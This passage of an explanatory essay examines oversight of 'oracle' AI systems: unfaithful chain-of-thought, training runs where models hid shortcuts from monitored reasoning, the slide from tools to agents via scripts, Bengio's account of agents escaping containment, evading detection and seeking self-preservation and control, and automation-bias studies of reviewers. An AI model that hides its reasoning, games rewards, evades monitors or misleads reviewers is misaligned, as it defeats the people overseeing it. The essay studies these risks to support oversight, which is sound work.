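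But a model can write plausible reasoning that omits what determined its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. According to Naru News, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A council might read a careful analysis of steel and concrete when the model had based its answer on a remark in the question that the mayor wanted a new bridge.

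Training can also make the reasoning less informative, as Google found by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone checking only the reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had got worse.

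In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Owners who want to rely on an oracle's reasoning should therefore hide it from whatever grades the oracle.

The more often a model leaves its shortcuts out of its reasoning, the less reassurance a reviewer can take from reasoning that looks innocent. Suppose 1 answer in 10 relies on a shortcut, and the model never mentions a shortcut that it didn't take. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the answer relied on one is 1.2% at the omission rate from the start of Google's run and 3.9% at the rate from the end. If the model mentioned only a quarter of its shortcuts, the chance would be 7.7%, hardly lower than the 10% the reviewer started with. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky,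 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

A model's written reasoning may also become less useful for checking as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models and some design changes help models solve problems without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers were already arguing in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

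Owners may not notice when this happens. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning better than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet.

Reading an oracle's reasoning is still worthwhile for reviewers, especially to find omissions. If the oracle's reasoning includes the fact that replacing the bridge would close the only road to the hospital, but its answer to the council leaves this out, a reviewer can catch the omission by comparing the two, even if she knows nothing about the road. If the fact is in neither, she has to learn it some other way.

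## Do the safeguards hold once answers are used routinely?

A reviewer can catch an omission only while she still reads the answers. Suppose a town's roads department asks its oracle every morning which repairs to do. At first, an engineer reads the list, removes anything that looks wrong and books the crews. After a year of sensible lists, she forwards them to the crews unread. The oracle is the same, but the department now carries out whatever it proposes, so the oracle has become a genie in Bostrom's sense. The department may then replace the engineer with a script, since forwarding a list doesn't require her expertise.

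### A loop with nobody in it

A scaffold script with a page of code would be enough to send the oracle the question "What should be done next?" each morning and carry out the reply.

| Step | What happens | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The script sends the oracle the overnight damage reports, the budget and the question | Question restrictions, because the question asks for actions and nobody decides each day whether to ask it |
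| 2 | The oracle replies with bookings, road closures and payments | Limits on the form of the answer, because the reply can contain anything the booking software accepts |
| 3 | The script carries out the reply at once | Answer review and the human decision |
| 4 | The script adds the reply and the day's results to a log, and sends the log with the next question | Resetting, because the log works as a memory even if the oracle starts from the same saved state every day |
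| 5 | The supplier compares results across towns and keeps the version that did best | Consequence-invariant training, because the effects of the answers now select the system |

The oracle in this loop could be the same one the engineer used to consult. The loop needs no new command, so it is closer to a sovereign than to a genie.

The department could put some of the safeguards back. For example, the script could book repairs under £5,000 by itself but need a person's approval to close a road. Each approval causes a delay, though, and the people who wrote the script to avoid delays will be tempted to raise the £5,000 limit.

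An oracle might even recommend the loop. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes asking an AI for the best plan its owners could carry out with their own resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The AI wouldn't need to want power to suggest this. If the council asked for the cheapest way to manage its roads, the script would be a good answer.

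### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about dangerous AI were neglecting a safer design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, though a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Tools and agents, he said, both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. In most existing software, programmers can choose either second step, so he expected they could do the same with a very advanced AI.

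Karnofsky distinguished this from an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent with its own goals, locked in a box. A tool would have no goal it could serve by misleading anyone.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that the explaining step was much harder than it sounded. A chess computer's reason for a move can be a tree of billions of positions, so a program that explains a hard answer has to select what to show people. If it selects the explanation that would make their beliefs most accurate, it is choosing words for their effect on readers, and its designers have to specify exactly which effects they want. He also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because human advice would not be worth the trouble.

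Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. People want a task done, not instructions for doing it, and waiting for a person slows the whole process. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests between teams that combined people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

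Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing but answer.

Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of AI safety, and that the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

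By late 2026 Gwern's economic argument looks right. AI companies train models specifically to use software and complete tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that they do so because users want it and it makes business sense. The argument about intelligence is harder to settle. Models still get most of their knowledge from learning to predict fixed text, which requires no agency, but reinforcement learning then makes them much better at reasoning.

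AI has remained a tool in some fields where mistakes are serious and a professional is accountable for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, while radiologists still made the final decision.

Karnofsky was right that acting on an answer is a separate step from producing it, since the same model can answer questions in a chat window or run a department through a script. But this makes his distinction between tools and agents less reassuring, because any customer who can write the script can turn the tool into an agent, whatever its developers intended.

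### Bengio's explanation of why agents misbehave

In 2026, AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* set out hypotheses about the causes.

The first cause of misbehavior in AI models is imitation. They start by learning to reproduce text written by people pursuing goals, and that text is full of self-preservation and attempts to gain control. Reinforcement learning then rewards models for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters, who can be flattered or deceived. After training, a model continues to behave as if it could still earn rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goal will tend to find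 these. Agents with overlapping goals also benefit from communicating with each other. Bengio expects larger models with longer training to be better at this search, and therefore to misbehave more seriously unless developers change how they train them.

His alternative is the disinterested predictor. If a town wants a system to act on the predictor's answers, Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice of actions to the scaffold, whose rules people can read. In the roads department's loop, the script would get the predictor's estimate of how likely each booking was to cause harm before carrying it out. This would restore an automatic check at step 3, but a person would still not check the bookings. LawZero acknowledges that the predictor could assess whether an action was likely to violate a moral principle but would not itself care. The town could also remove the check if it found it too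 slow.

### How often do professionals follow wrong advice?

Even if the department keeps its engineer, she has to recognise bad advice. Most of the best recent evidence on whether professionals do this comes from medicine.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

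In 48 cases the doctor had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The doctors abandoned the right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. Nearly all the damage happened when a doctor thought that at least one of the AI's sources supported its answer:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Cases | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's wrong answer | 23 | 15 (65%) |
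| None supported it | 25 | 2 (8%) |

A doctor who was already starting to agree with the AI may have read its sources more favorably, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a manipulative oracle could mislead an engineer more effectively by attaching a real report that seemed to support its answer.

Other studies found lower rates, partly because they counted differently. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led an expert to give up a correct estimate about 7% of the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct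 advice than to accept incorrect advice, and rejecting correct advice is also harmful if the adviser is usually right.

Results were much worse in teaching. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label judged wrongly 66% of the time, compared with about 76% for people recruited online. Some of those questions were presumably hard anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on them.

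Professionals can also miss what the AI leaves out. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. An engineer given an AI's list of repairs might likewise stop looking for damage that isn't on it.

Advice can even change whether people give an answer. Across five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy only partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know.

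Some evidence points the other way. According to Sánchez, doctors in one experiment did about as badly with the same wrong advice when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader reached the right decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI rather than a person. And in a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests the doctors who used it were not copying its assessments, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

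### Do training, time or seeing the advice later help?

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered this skill. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Doctors whose suggestions contained no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

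Warnings about particular answers seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 trained doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each answer based on ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The traffic light is a simple way of asking several oracles, so it would probably fail on errors that all the models share.

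In the pathology study, experts under time pressure relied more on the AI. They did not make mistakes more often, but when wrong advice misled them, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, also found that experience helped. After false alarms from an AI, the share of healthy scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

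Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has not clearly helped. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion first with doctors who recorded their own diagnosis first. They averaged 85% and 82%, which was not a significant difference, and both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show whether committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice. The doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues all committed first, and they still gave up more than a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

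Everett and colleagues told the AI to form its own opinion before considering the doctor's, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. An engineer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it without stating her own.

### Ten thousand answers a day

Suppose a national benefits office gets 10,000 answers a day from an oracle and wants a person to spend five minutes checking each one. That takes about 833 hours a day. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the office needs 139 reviewers on duty. If it runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, it has to employ about 195, before allowing for holidays and illness. At £30 an hour, the review costs £25,000 a day, or about £9 million a year.

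An office with only 20 reviewers has 120 hours of reviewing time a day. The reviewers could spend 43 seconds on every answer or the full five minutes on about one in seven. Managers may prefer the first option because they can say that a person has seen every answer. But 43 seconds is less than a quarter of the time evaluators had in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where a model learned to convince hurried reviewers of false answers.

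Letting the AI decide which answers need attention would save reviewers time, but an oracle that steers its readers could then choose which of its own answers they skim. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that uses this kind of sorting. It can show radiologists a list of only the scans an AI has tagged as normal, so that they can read them faster one after another. This is sensible if the tags are reliable.

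Even small obstacles to correcting answers matter at this volume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If approving an answer takes one click and rejecting it requires filling out a form, the office's reviewers will probably approve too many.

Stored answers can also become training data for other models, and may pass on traits that no reader would notice.

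### Why review wears away

A long record of correct answers makes careful reading seem pointless. If 1 answer in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer who checks 72 each working day will see a bad one roughly twice a year. On almost all the other days, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will have the same results as one who reads carefully.

Trust can also build much faster than that. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they thought was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers did not vary the number of correct suggestions at the start, so the experiment can't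 show how much these contributed to the fall.

Reducing review as evidence accumulates can be reasonable, as in the staged review of acne prescriptions in Utah. Karnofsky himself suggested letting a tool skip some human checks on its data collection once the collection had proved reliable. But a record of good answers covers only the kinds of question people have already asked. Ten thousand good answers about potholes are little evidence that the roads department can trust the system's advice on demolishing a bridge, but an engineer used to approving its list may approve that too.

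Speed adds to the pressure. If the oracle takes ten seconds to produce an answer and the review takes five minutes, dropping the review makes each answer available 31 times as fast. A firm that does this can charge less than its rivals and reply almost at once, and its customers may not notice any difference in the answers for years. A careful firm can keep reviewing answers if its customers pay for it, but a legal duty to review would be more dependable because it would bind the firm's rivals too. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

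Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Sánchez reports a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only an early sign. If the effect is real, an office can't assume that its staff could take over if the oracle failed.

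Owners can measure some of this decline. Sánchez proposes tracking how often professionals overrule an AI and testing them regularly without it. An office could also slip known errors into the answers and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners see. If reviewers who once caught nine planted errors in ten now catch four, the office knows its review has weakened. A good score is less informative, since an oracle trying to mislead its reviewers might make errors that look nothing like the planted ones.
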